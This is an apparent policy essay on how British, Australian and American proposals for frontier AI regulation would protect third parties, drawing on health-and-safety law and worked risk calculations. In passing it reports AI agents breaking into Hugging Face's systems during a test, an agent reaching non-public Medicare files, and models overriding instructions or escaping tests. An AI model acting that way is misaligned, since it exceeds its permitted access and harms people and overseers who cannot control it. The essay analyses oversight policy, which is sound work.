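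The White House has preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures could be useful, but the accord has no legal force. A company could drop its auditor without breaking the law, and anyone injured as a result could not sue under the accord.

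### Licensed private regulators

Dean Ball, who wrote the paper on entity-based regulation with Ramakrishnan, has also proposed that private bodies should do most of the regulating. The government would license and oversee them, and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that met its private regulator's standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, similarly proposed that certification would give a developer a defence against some claims for injury and property damage.

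The case for licensed private regulators is mostly about expertise. A private body can pay engineers what developers pay them and can rewrite its standards in weeks, while a government agency may need years to make a rule. Several bodies could try different methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of one that did bad work much more easily than it could replace a bad agency.

Competition could also make private regulators lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments while being paid by the banks that sold them. A private AI regulator would similarly depend on developers for its income, so it would stay strict only if it feared losing its licence more than losing customers. Officials would need enough expertise to recognise when a private regulator was too lenient, but the scheme is based on the assumption that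 they lack it.

Third parties would also lose a possible source of compensation. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to attack a hospital and causes $30 million of damage. The criminal has no money, and the model's certificate protects the developer from the hospital's lawsuit. The hospital loses its chance to recover the $30 million, even though it did not choose the private regulator and had no say in its standards.

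The FRONTIER Act also uses licensed private bodies, but very large developers could not opt out and would get no immunity. The bill would protect the verifiers instead. If a model that a verifier had assessed led to a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion worth of data could not sue the verifier at all. Some protection is reasonable, because few people would take the job if one honest mistake could ruin them. But there is little reason to protect a verifier that deliberately ignored a danger to someone's property.

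### Leaving it to the courts

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, in some cases without proof that it was careless. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has proposed a model bill that applies this approach to AI. The main advantage of product liability is that injured people can bring a case and receive the money themselves, without having to persuade an agency to act. There is also no agency for companies to capture. Courts can also compensate for a single death. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead in a case about a teenager's suicide, the kind of harm that SB 53 leaves out.

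The threat of lawsuits also deters carelessness, but less so when an accident would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $200 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would prevent expected damage worth twice its cost, but the developer would save money by not buying it. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between the developer's expected loss and the public's, if an insurer would cover a loss that size.

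Product liability law also fits some third parties badly. OpenAI never sold the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so that model might not count as a product. Hugging Face could still claim negligence, but American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties had no prior relationship. Liability therefore works best alongside a regulator. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both preserve people's rights to sue under other laws, though the RAISE Act expressly creates no new one.

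### Which companies, and who else

The Hugging Face breach strengthened Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies rather than models. A test based on computing power can also go out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. State laws already regulate companies to some extent, since a developer's framework covers its internal governance as well as its models.

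This approach makes it important to cover the right companies. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that had spent $2 billion on development but sold only $100 million of services a year would not need a framework. The FRONTIER Act would cover it, because the bill's test for a large developer is $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of spending over three years. But a well-funded laboratory with no sales would escape the main duties under both. A test based on spending alone would suit third parties better, because revenue roughly measures sales to customers, and a model that earns nothing can still injure third parties.

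Developers can fairly complain that these laws put almost every duty on them. In the hospital attack, a criminal gave the orders, and the hospitals may have ignored a free software update for months. If installing the update would have cost each of the 200 hospitals $10,000, they could have prevented the attack for $2 million. Making the developer spend $50 million to prevent it would be wasteful. The RAISE Act lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate the businesses that use AI.

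But a developer is often the only party that knows what its model can do before an attack. The patients could not update the hospital's software, and the hospital could not test the model. A law can require the hospital to maintain its computers and the developer to control its model, and neither party's failure should excuse the other's.

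## Britain and Australia: proposals for a new frontier AI regulator

Britain has government experts who test frontier AI models, but no frontier AI law for them to enforce. California has such a law, although no official there can inspect a developer. In November 2026 a committee of MPs proposed a British regulator that could stop a developer from training or releasing a model, and the Australian government said it would create its own regulator. Neither government has published a bill to create one, so the objectives of both regulators are undecided.

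### What Britain has now

The British government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its annual budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives around $10 million. But developers choose whether to let AISI test their models. If a developer refuses, or disagrees with AISI about whether a model is safe, AISI cannot compel the developer to do anything.

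Britain's other regulators deal with particular uses of AI. At least 13 have some responsibility for it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that their powers over AI begin when somebody deploys it. None of them can approve or refuse a new AI product in advance.

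Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) noted. The government has still not introduced a bill to do this. After the Hugging Face breach, Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked ministers in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether developers' voluntary commitments were still enough.

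The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told another committee chair on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also wrote that the government's "overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people". A statutory objective in those words would protect a British hospital harmed by a model, whether or not the hospital used it, but would not protect Hugging Face, which is American, or anyone abroad who might be injured by a model trained in London.

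### The Commons committee's report

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held its first hearing on the subject on 13 October. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), and then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The companies told MPs they would not release unsafe models. But each uses a different safety threshold and judges for itself whether a model meets it, according to a summary of the committee's findings by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers.

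The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It compares five approaches to the risks of AI:

- targeted laws against known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights someone breaches
- criminal offences for misusing models
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

The committee thinks Britain may need all five, because each has limits on its own. For example, criminal offences aimed at people who misuse models would not have deterred the Hugging Face breach, because no human had told OpenAI's agents to attack. Rights and remedies help victims who know who harmed them, but Hugging Face did not know this when it first disclosed the breach. A targeted law would have worked only if Parliament had foreseen that kind of accident.

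A duty to prevent harm is the most promising of the five for third parties because it could have applied to OpenAI's test without Parliament having to predict how the test would go wrong. Its value depends on how Parliament defines harm. If Parliament reused the Online Safety Act's definition, which covers only physical and psychological harm, the new duty would not protect a company that lost data and money either.

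The case for a convention is that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, and the committee describes these companies as beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator could suspend a service in Britain, but it would struggle to stop a training run in the United States.

### Ten gaps

The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's protection against frontier AI:

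1. The law does not define unacceptable harms or say how much risk is too much.
2. Officials have no legal power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing and internal use are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to produce a safety assessment, open to independent scrutiny, before releasing a high-risk system.
6. They do not have to report incidents or near misses.
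7. Officials cannot restrict or halt unsafe development or release.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate routes to compensation and other redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Some of these gaps affect both users and third parties, but the fourth mainly affects third parties, because a model that a developer uses only internally has no customers to harm. Including near misses in the sixth gap is also useful, because California mostly requires reports only after a death or injury, and the EU's wording leaves it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach.

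The eighth gap concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. Suppose a regulator learns, a week after a model's release, that it can help attackers break into hospitals. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can block the dangerous requests that afternoon. But if 50,000 people have downloaded it, they still have their copies. The regulator can then do little except warn the hospitals, so any other protection has to come before release.

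But open-weight models can protect third parties too. Hugging Face used one to analyse the attack after the commercial models' safety filters had blocked its requests. A rule for irreversible releases should account for that benefit but require good evidence of it.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a new regulator separate from AISI. According to SCL, the regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks the developer cannot control. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

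How much danger strangers should have to live with is a political choice, which is a good reason to give this decision to ministers. Voters can remove a government that chooses badly, but not an engineer at AISI, let alone one at OpenAI. The drawback is that ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain, so a minister could set a lenient limit that the regulator would have to enforce.

The three roles would also be harder to separate than the committee's summary suggests. Suppose ministers decide that no model may create more than a 1% chance a year of a cyberattack that closes a large hospital. AISI tests a new model and estimates the chance at between 0.5% and 3%. The limit falls within that range, so the regulator still has to decide whether to allow the release. A regulator whose objective was to protect the public would probably hold the model back until the developer could narrow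 the range. A regulator that also had to encourage the use of AI could point to the lower figure and allow the release.

Neither the summary of *Guardrails for growth* nor SCL's account of the recommendations mentions an objective for the regulator. The committee's general aims are to protect the public, help consumers use AI safely and give businesses the confidence to adopt it. "The public" includes third parties, so a drafter could reasonably base an objective on the first aim and exempt the regulator from the growth duty.

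The report's summary offers a less suitable objective, calling for a government strategy that would "maximise public trust and so accelerate the diffusion of AI". That may be sensible for a government, but it would be a poor instruction to a safety regulator, because measures that improve safety can reduce public trust. If an agent escapes from a test and the developer catches it in time, publishing the details would help other developers avoid the same mistake, but it would also make the public more nervous. A regulator that had to maximise trust would therefore have a reason not to publicise the near misses that the committee wants developers to report.

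The committee also says that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and "with what right of challenge". If Parliament gave the public a right to challenge a limit, third parties would be better off than people living near American nuclear plants were under the NRC's 1986 manual, which let only the plant's owner appeal.

### Should AISI be the regulator?

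The LabourList article argues that AISI should become the regulator because it already has the technical expertise. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that frontier AI may need more centralised oversight but opposes turning AISI into a regulator. The two disagree largely about whether developers would still cooperate with AISI if it could punish them.

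Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in April and discovers in March that the model can get round a safeguard. AISI cannot currently delay the release, so if the developer tells AISI, its researchers may help to fix the problem and the developer loses nothing. If AISI could delay the release, telling it might cost the developer millions of pounds. The developer might then say nothing until it had a fix, or hand over only what the law required, and AISI would know less despite its greater power.

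One reply is that AISI's current access depends on developers' goodwill, which they can withdraw when access matters most. The Commons committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or disclosure of incidents. The developers with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse. A legal power would at least secure their test records, even if it did not make them candid. The present arrangement has also had failures, since AISI's work before release did not stop Grok from producing sexualised images.

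Developers may also be less hostile to regulation than the objection assumes. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI now favours mandatory rules for the largest developers, including independent assessments and criteria for when development should slow or stop. It adds that OpenAI can afford expensive testing more easily than smaller rivals. But a company that supports regulation in general may still hesitate to volunteer a flaw that would delay its own product.

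Separating the two bodies, as the committee proposes, only partly solves this. A developer would assume that anything it told AISI could reach the regulator. If Parliament banned AISI from passing the information on, the regulator might approve a model that AISI knew to be dangerous. A workable compromise would let AISI pass on evidence of serious danger but stop the regulator from using information a developer had volunteered to fine that developer. The regulator could still delay the model's release, so the developer would still be somewhat reluctant to share information.

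A better argument for separation is that AISI offers developers its expertise, and a body that has helped design a safeguard is badly placed to judge whether it is good enough. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem when it subsidised reactor research and then licensed the reactors.

One drawback of separation is that Britain would need two groups of engineers from a small pool that developers also recruit from. The small pool also creates conflicts of interest. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. A new regulator would need clear rules about such appointments from the start.

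### A regulator for people's rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. It also recommended a new Act and a new regulator, but it started from individual rights, including equality, privacy and an effective remedy. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that the proposals were fundamentally about people being able to "know when AI is being used in the decisions that affect" them.

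A right to know about and challenge decisions made with AI would protect some third parties very well. If a council uses a model to decide which tenants get repairs first, a tenant at the bottom of the list has bought nothing from the developer and may never have seen the model. Consumer law gives her little protection, but this right would help her directly.

It is less well suited to a cyberattack. Hospital patients have a right to life, and human rights law can also protect a company's property, but a patient who suffers because the hospital's computers have failed has no AI decision to challenge. The committee did take such dangers seriously. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* says the committee treated OpenAI's July incident as evidence that AI systems can override instructions. A regulator built on the committee's report would need an objective that covered attacks and accidents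 as clearly as unfair decisions.

The new body could set codes of practice and impose sanctions, and it would be the central point of contact for people worried about AI, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026) adds that the body could test systems before they reached the market and withdraw risky ones. Some uses, such as subliminal techniques, would be illegal, and the government would consult the public on the list.

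Ludlam and colleagues think the body could lack specialist knowledge of each sector, because it would cover AI in all of them. Existing regulators made a similar point in February, when they told the committee they preferred a coordinating body. They also asked for more money. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair said was equivalent to a 35% cut. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, answered the case against a single regulator by comparing AI to medicines, which have their own regulator even though other bodies deal with patients' privacy.

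The greater danger for third parties affected by frontier models is that a regulator will neglect them. A body that handled every complaint about AI might receive thousands about recruitment software and benefit decisions, and hardly any about what a developer was testing internally. If Biber is right about measurable goals, its staff would probably put those complaints ahead of overseeing internal testing. A separate frontier regulator, or a division with its own budget, would reduce that risk.

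### Coordination, principles and licences

Lord Holmes of Richmond proposed a lighter arrangement in his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, first introduced in the Lords in 2023. The bill would create an AI Authority to check that existing regulators were taking account of AI and to look for gaps between them. In a Lords debate in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer was still calling for two of the bill's main ideas, putting AI principles into law and having businesses appoint officers responsible for AI.

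The bill's proportionality principle would require the burden of a rule to be weighed against the risk to "consumers and others", among other things. "Others" would include third parties. But the principle also refers to Britain's international competitiveness, so a developer could cite it as easily as a victim could. An authority of this kind might have noticed that no British regulator supervised developers' internal tests, and would then have had to persuade someone else to supervise them.

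Some policy researchers would instead give a frontier regulator a few broad principles to enforce, chiefly that developers must not impose intolerable risks on society. This wording covers people who have never used a model. It also suggests a limit that developers could not cross however much their subscribers benefited, much like the American standard of adequate protection for nuclear reactors. But like "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act, it leaves out harms that are intolerable to the few people affected but tolerable to society, such as the ruin of one small company.

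ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), favours licensing, which would require a developer to get the regulator's permission before training a powerful model. If the regulator had not finished its assessment, the developer would have to wait, whereas under the Commons committee's plan the regulator would have to intervene to hold up the training run. Licensing therefore protects third parties better when the regulator is short of staff, although it also lets a slow regulator delay a harmless model.

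The LabourList article went further, proposing to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. Mondaq mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, introduced in Parliament as a private member's bill, and TechRadar reports that more than 70 MPs and peers have backed calls for a ban. A ban would protect everyone equally, and Parliament would set the limit itself. But a developer may not know how capable a model will be until after training, so officials would still have to decide which training runs were too dangerous to start.

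### The government's position

Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave evidence on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. He read from a letter in which AISI said it believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to control them. He also said that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. There was no evidence that they had taken personal data, and payments were continuing. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

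He did not announce an AI bill or a regulator. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" on which he wants international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

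Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. In the meantime, he has asked developers to be transparent and work with AISI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The Commons committee supports an international agreement but warned that seeking one must not delay safeguards at home. That warning seems right, because most of the leading Western developers are based in the United States, and Associated Press reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Waiting for his agreement may delay protection for British third parties for a long time.

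The government does plan to pass one relevant law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would set stricter security requirements for hospitals, energy and water companies and other providers of essential services, and extend them to data centres and companies that run other organisations' IT. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill should make hospitals harder to attack, but its duties fall mainly on the organisations that attackers target and on their suppliers. A hospital would have to spend more on defending itself against attacks that use a model it never bought, while the model's developer would have no matching duty to make the model less dangerous. The government has also put another £500 million towards testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences, including those of schools, hospitals and councils, so taxpayers will bear part of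 the cost.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia's government has gone further, after its own incident. An OpenAI agent got into a government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman.

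Late or incomplete disclosure can cause further harm. If an agent has copied a password, the victim can make the copy useless by changing the password, but only after learning of the theft. If the developer spends three weeks deciding what to say, the victim remains exposed during that time.

A rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet made 18 recommendations. It asked the government to consider compulsory reporting, within fixed time limits, of cyber incidents involving agents and of "misaligned" behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. It also suggested considering changes to the criminal law for serious misconduct. The government accepted the recommendations, which commits it to considering these measures but not to adopting them.

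On 10 November, the day it released those recommendations, the government announced that it would legislate. Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia would have to:

1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models
3. allow independent evaluation
4. notify the government of incidents rapidly
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
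6. respond to updated standards as the technology changes

A "targeted regulator" would enforce these duties with significant penalties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The Commons committee proposed a similar division of roles in Britain. Each of the six duties reflects early advice that an Australian parliamentary committee sent to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in October.

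The duties would cover much of what went wrong at Hugging Face, because they apply during development as well as after release. But they would bind only companies that want to operate in Australia. If an overseas laboratory with no Australian customers lost control of an agent, and the agent broke into a Perth hospital's computer systems, the laboratory might have no duties under the new law. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness, since it applies to models on the EU market. Both use market access as leverage to protect people who may not be customers, so they have no leverage over developers that do not want to sell there.

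Most of the details are undecided. The government has not said which companies count as frontier developers, what "rapidly" means, how large the penalties will be, or whether directors could face them personally. It also has not settled the regulator's objective. The definitions of "serious risk" and "incident" could matter as much to third parties as the objective does. If Australia copied California's threshold for catastrophic risk, the intrusion that prompted the law would fall far below it.

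Another open question is whether to extend "limited use" protections, which restrict how officials can use information that a company volunteers about an incident. The parliamentary committee recommended extending them to frontier developers, and the rapid review asked the government to explore something similar. If OpenAI reported an intrusion on the first day, for example, the regulator might be unable to use that report in a case against the company. Like the safe harbour that LawAI raised for the EU, these protections could encourage companies to report sooner. But the law should still let the regulator use evidence it finds itself, and let victims get the facts they need to repair the damage or sue.

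The proposals differ most in what they would let a regulator stop:

| Proposal | Whom it would protect | Who would set the limit | What the regulator could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons business committee | The public, though its summary gives no statutory objective | Ministers, on AISI's evidence | High-risk training and testing, releases, and services already running |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | People whose rights AI threatens | Parliament for banned uses; the regulator through its codes | Risky systems, before or after they reach the market |
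| Lord Holmes's bill | Consumers and others | Mostly existing regulators | Nothing directly |
| Principles-based regulator | Society as a whole | The regulator, by interpreting "intolerable" | Activities that breach the principle |
| ControlAI's licensing | The public | The regulator, through licences | Training without a licence |
| Ban on superintelligence | Everyone | Parliament | Attempts to develop superintelligence |
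| Australian government | Undecided | The new law and its standards | No power to stop a model announced |

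## Writing an objective that protects third parties

Britain's law on safety at work is a good precedent for drafting the British or Australian regulator's objective. It requires a chemical company to protect the families who live beside its plant, even if they have never bought anything from the company.

### The Health and Safety at Work Act

Section 1 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* sets out the purposes of the Act's main part. They include securing the health, safety and welfare of people at work, and protecting "persons other than persons at work" against risks to health or safety from work activities. These risks include those from "the manner of conducting an undertaking", so the Act covers how a company runs its business as well as the state of its machinery.

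Section 3 of the Act places a matching duty on employers to run their businesses so that, "so far as is reasonably practicable", they do not expose people outside their workforce to health or safety risks. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces much of the Act. Its guidance for inspectors cites a Court of Appeal decision about the Science Museum. The court held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so inspectors can act before an accident happens.

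According to HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA*, section 3 applies when an employer or self-employed person, in running a business, creates a risk to someone outside its workforce. A London developer whose model helped criminals shut down a hospital's computers might meet that test. But HSE has mostly dealt with AI as something employers use. HSE's board minutes (2026) record that employers must already manage the risks AI creates in their workplaces.

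Another objective in section 1 is to control dangerous substances and prevent people from acquiring them unlawfully. An AI law could treat model weights the same way.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

In the leading case on "reasonably practicable", an underground roadway in a mine collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make such roads secure unless it could prove that this was not reasonably practicable (CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017)). The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to *Reasonably Practicable*, a summary on the website of Barbados's labour department.

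The Court of Appeal held in 1949 that the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner could leave the risk alone only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Section 40 of the 1974 Act also puts the burden of proof on the employer. An employer will therefore lose if it shows only that the sacrifice slightly outweighs the risk.

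UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft from an association of pipeline operators, summarises HSE's version of the test. A company may refuse a safety measure if:

> cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The benefit is the value of the harm the measure would prevent. No court has fixed the factor, and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors started from evidence HSE gave to a public inquiry in 1987, which suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

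A measure that prevents £1 million of harm to the public could thus be compulsory even if it costs £10 million, although it would fail an ordinary cost–benefit test. *ALARP*, a paper on the principle of keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable", tries to resolve this conflict. If the money were public, it would be fair to object that the other £9 million could save more lives in a health service. The objection doesn't carry over to a developer, which would probably not spend the money it saved by skipping a safeguard on health care.

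HSE also tells inspectors to count lost production and temporary shutdowns as costs, so an AI developer could include the revenue it would lose by delaying a release. The developer's ability to pay does not count. If several measures pass the test, the company must adopt whichever option or combination leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and reduces risk nearly as much.

### Whom the objective covers

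A drafter could direct the regulator to protect "the public in the United Kingdom" or "persons anywhere, whether or not they use a frontier model". The narrower wording covers patients of a British hospital. The wider wording also covers foreign victims such as Hugging Face, because "person" in a British statute normally includes a company.

There is a case for protecting people in other countries, though ministers may not want a British regulator to delay a British product for their sake. A model trained in London can attack a computer in Lagos as easily as one in Leeds, and Britain will want other countries to protect British hospitals from developers in those countries.

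Neither wording excludes users. Limiting the objective to non-users would be a mistake, because a victim can be both a user and an affected third party, and developers would argue about which category applied. But users are more likely to complain, so the objective could mention non-users "in particular" to help officials remember them.

Energy law protects "existing and future" consumers, and an AI law could use the same phrase about people. This would matter most for open-weight models, because copies could still help attackers years after release. The regulator would also have to decide how much weight to give later harms. HSE's guidance on cost–benefit analysis in effect discounts health and safety benefits by 1.5% a year, and costs by 3.5%. A £2 million benefit 30 years away is worth about £1.3 million today at the rate for benefits, but would be worth about £0.7 million at the rate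 for costs.

### Which harms count

The 1974 Act's phrase, "risks to health or safety", would leave out stolen data and wrecked servers. Wider wording, such as "death, serious injury, serious damage to property or data, or serious disruption of an essential service", would cover the Hugging Face breach.

If the objective left "harm" undefined, it would cover too much. A translation agency that loses customers to a chatbot has suffered a harm, and a regulator that tried to prevent it would be protecting businesses from competition. The word "serious" is also safer than a numerical threshold. If the objective used SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, the regulator would have no duty to prevent an attack that killed or seriously injured 40 people.

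### How much protection

The objective could read, "The Regulator must ensure that developers reduce risks to the public so far as is reasonably practicable." Another version could add, "and must not permit a risk above the tolerable limit, whatever its benefits."

The two wordings differ in effect when a risk is high and no affordable safeguard exists. Under the first wording, the developer can carry on. HSE accepts that it could not reject a dangerous design if the "very essence or ethos of the business" depended on it, though it expects such cases to be rare. They might be more common in AI, since a company that sells a model for finding software flaws could say the dangerous ability is the product. Under the second wording, the regulator would have to stop the developer.

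HSE itself uses a limit of this kind. It still relies on the framework in its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which divides risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. This band starts at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. In the middle band, people will tolerate a risk for its benefits as long as the company reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom band are trivial and usually need little further action. The "adequate protection" standard in American nuclear law sets a similar limit without a number.

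### Ranking and limits

"The Regulator must protect the public and support innovation" would create two equal aims. A better wording is: "Where two measures protect the public equally well, the Regulator must prefer the one that costs developers and users less." This wording keeps the most useful part of a secondary objective without making growth an aim.

The purposes of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 do not include economic growth, but the growth duty now applies to the Health and Safety Executive, which describes its approach as protecting people "while enabling innovation and growth". An AI statute should exempt the regulator from that duty.

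Parliament must also choose between "The Regulator must set and publish the tolerable limit" and "The Secretary of State must set the tolerable limit by regulations". HSE set its own limits in a policy document. A regulator can revise limits quickly as evidence changes, but it does not answer to voters as ministers do.

Public tolerance of a risk also depends on more than its probability. In 1993, four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay. The historic risk of death at adventure centres was low, and HSE says licensing is normally for activities that could seriously endanger large numbers of people. But a consultation requested by ministers showed that the public wanted licensing, which began in 1996. A regulator that looked only at the death rate would probably not have introduced it. This is a reason to let elected ministers set the limit for AI, provided they have to publish the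 expert advice they receive.

### What the law would make a developer spend

Suppose that a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people in Britain. Assume that preventing one death is worth £2 million, that the disproportion factor is 10, and that a safeguard would remove the risk completely. (The £2 million is a round assumption. The official value changes over time, and should replace it in any real calculation.)

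The expected number of deaths is 10,000 ÷ 1,000, or 10 a year. Preventing them is worth £20 million a year, and multiplying by 10 gives £200 million. The developer would have to adopt the safeguard if it cost up to that amount a year, or up to £100 million a year if it removed only half the risk.

The answer changes in proportion to the probability:

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths a year | Value of preventing them | Most the law would demand a year |
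|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | £200 million | £2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | £20 million | £200 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | £2 million | £20 million |

A large developer could easily afford the £20 million in the last row. If the regulator treated this as a low risk and used HSE's factor of 2, the figure would fall to £4 million. In the first row, £2 billion would be a heavy cost even for a large developer. But if the only effective safeguard cost £3 billion, the developer could lawfully do without it and release a model with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 10,000 people. The spending test therefore needs a limit alongside it.

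HSE's limit on the risk to each individual would not help. Britain has about 70 million people, so a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 gives the average person a 1 in 7 million chance of dying from it each year. That risk would not reach the individual limit of 1 in 10,000 until the disaster was 70% likely every year.

HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It regards an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The chance would be fifty times that limit for the model in the first row, five times for the one in the second row, and half the limit for the one in the third.

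That still seems lenient, because the limit is the same for 50 deaths as for 10,000. Some industries plot the permitted frequency of an accident against the number of deaths, so that worse accidents have to be rarer. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* describes this method and says that regulators' limits vary widely. If the permitted chance fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 10,000 deaths would be 200 times lower than for 50, or 1 in a million. Even the model in the third row would exceed that limit by a factor of 100.

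A limit also has to be binding. By 2009, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the limit for large accidents. The now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* stated that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". Companies were to make cheap or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily.

### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

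No AI model has killed 10,000 people, so any estimate that one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so is partly a guess. HSE faced the same objection over nuclear power, where many experts thought the risks too uncertain to quantify, though nuclear engineers at least had records of how often pumps and valves failed. HSE's guidance acknowledges that uncertainty is usually greatest for unlikely events with severe consequences, and a frontier AI disaster would be such an event.

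But many decisions do not need a precise figure. If a safeguard would remove the risk for £15 million a year, the developer must adopt it in every row of the table. If the safeguard costs £150 million, the developer can refuse it only by showing that the chance is well below 1 in 1,000. The burden of proof is on the developer, so it cannot use ignorance as an excuse. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says that a company that rejects a measure as too expensive should usually repeat its calculations with different assumptions.

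This reply works less well for a limit. If a developer puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 and AISI puts it at 1 in 1,000, no existing data will show which is right, and the regulator has to decide whom to believe. HSE's 2001 document accepts that under uncertainty a regulator may need to focus on how bad the consequences would be rather than how likely they are. That is reasonable when 10,000 lives could be lost, but it also makes the numerical limit less objective than it looks.

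### Is "the public" too vague?

An objective to protect everyone gives a regulator little help in deciding whom to protect first. HSE calls the scope of section 3 "very broad" and has a separate policy on when to enforce it. *Priorities for Enforcement of Section 3 of the HSWA 1974* (2025) gives the section less priority where other regulators have responsibilities, as they do for large reservoirs and consumer safety. An AI regulator could sensibly leave misleading advertisements to other bodies too, but few of them would oversee a developer's internal tests.

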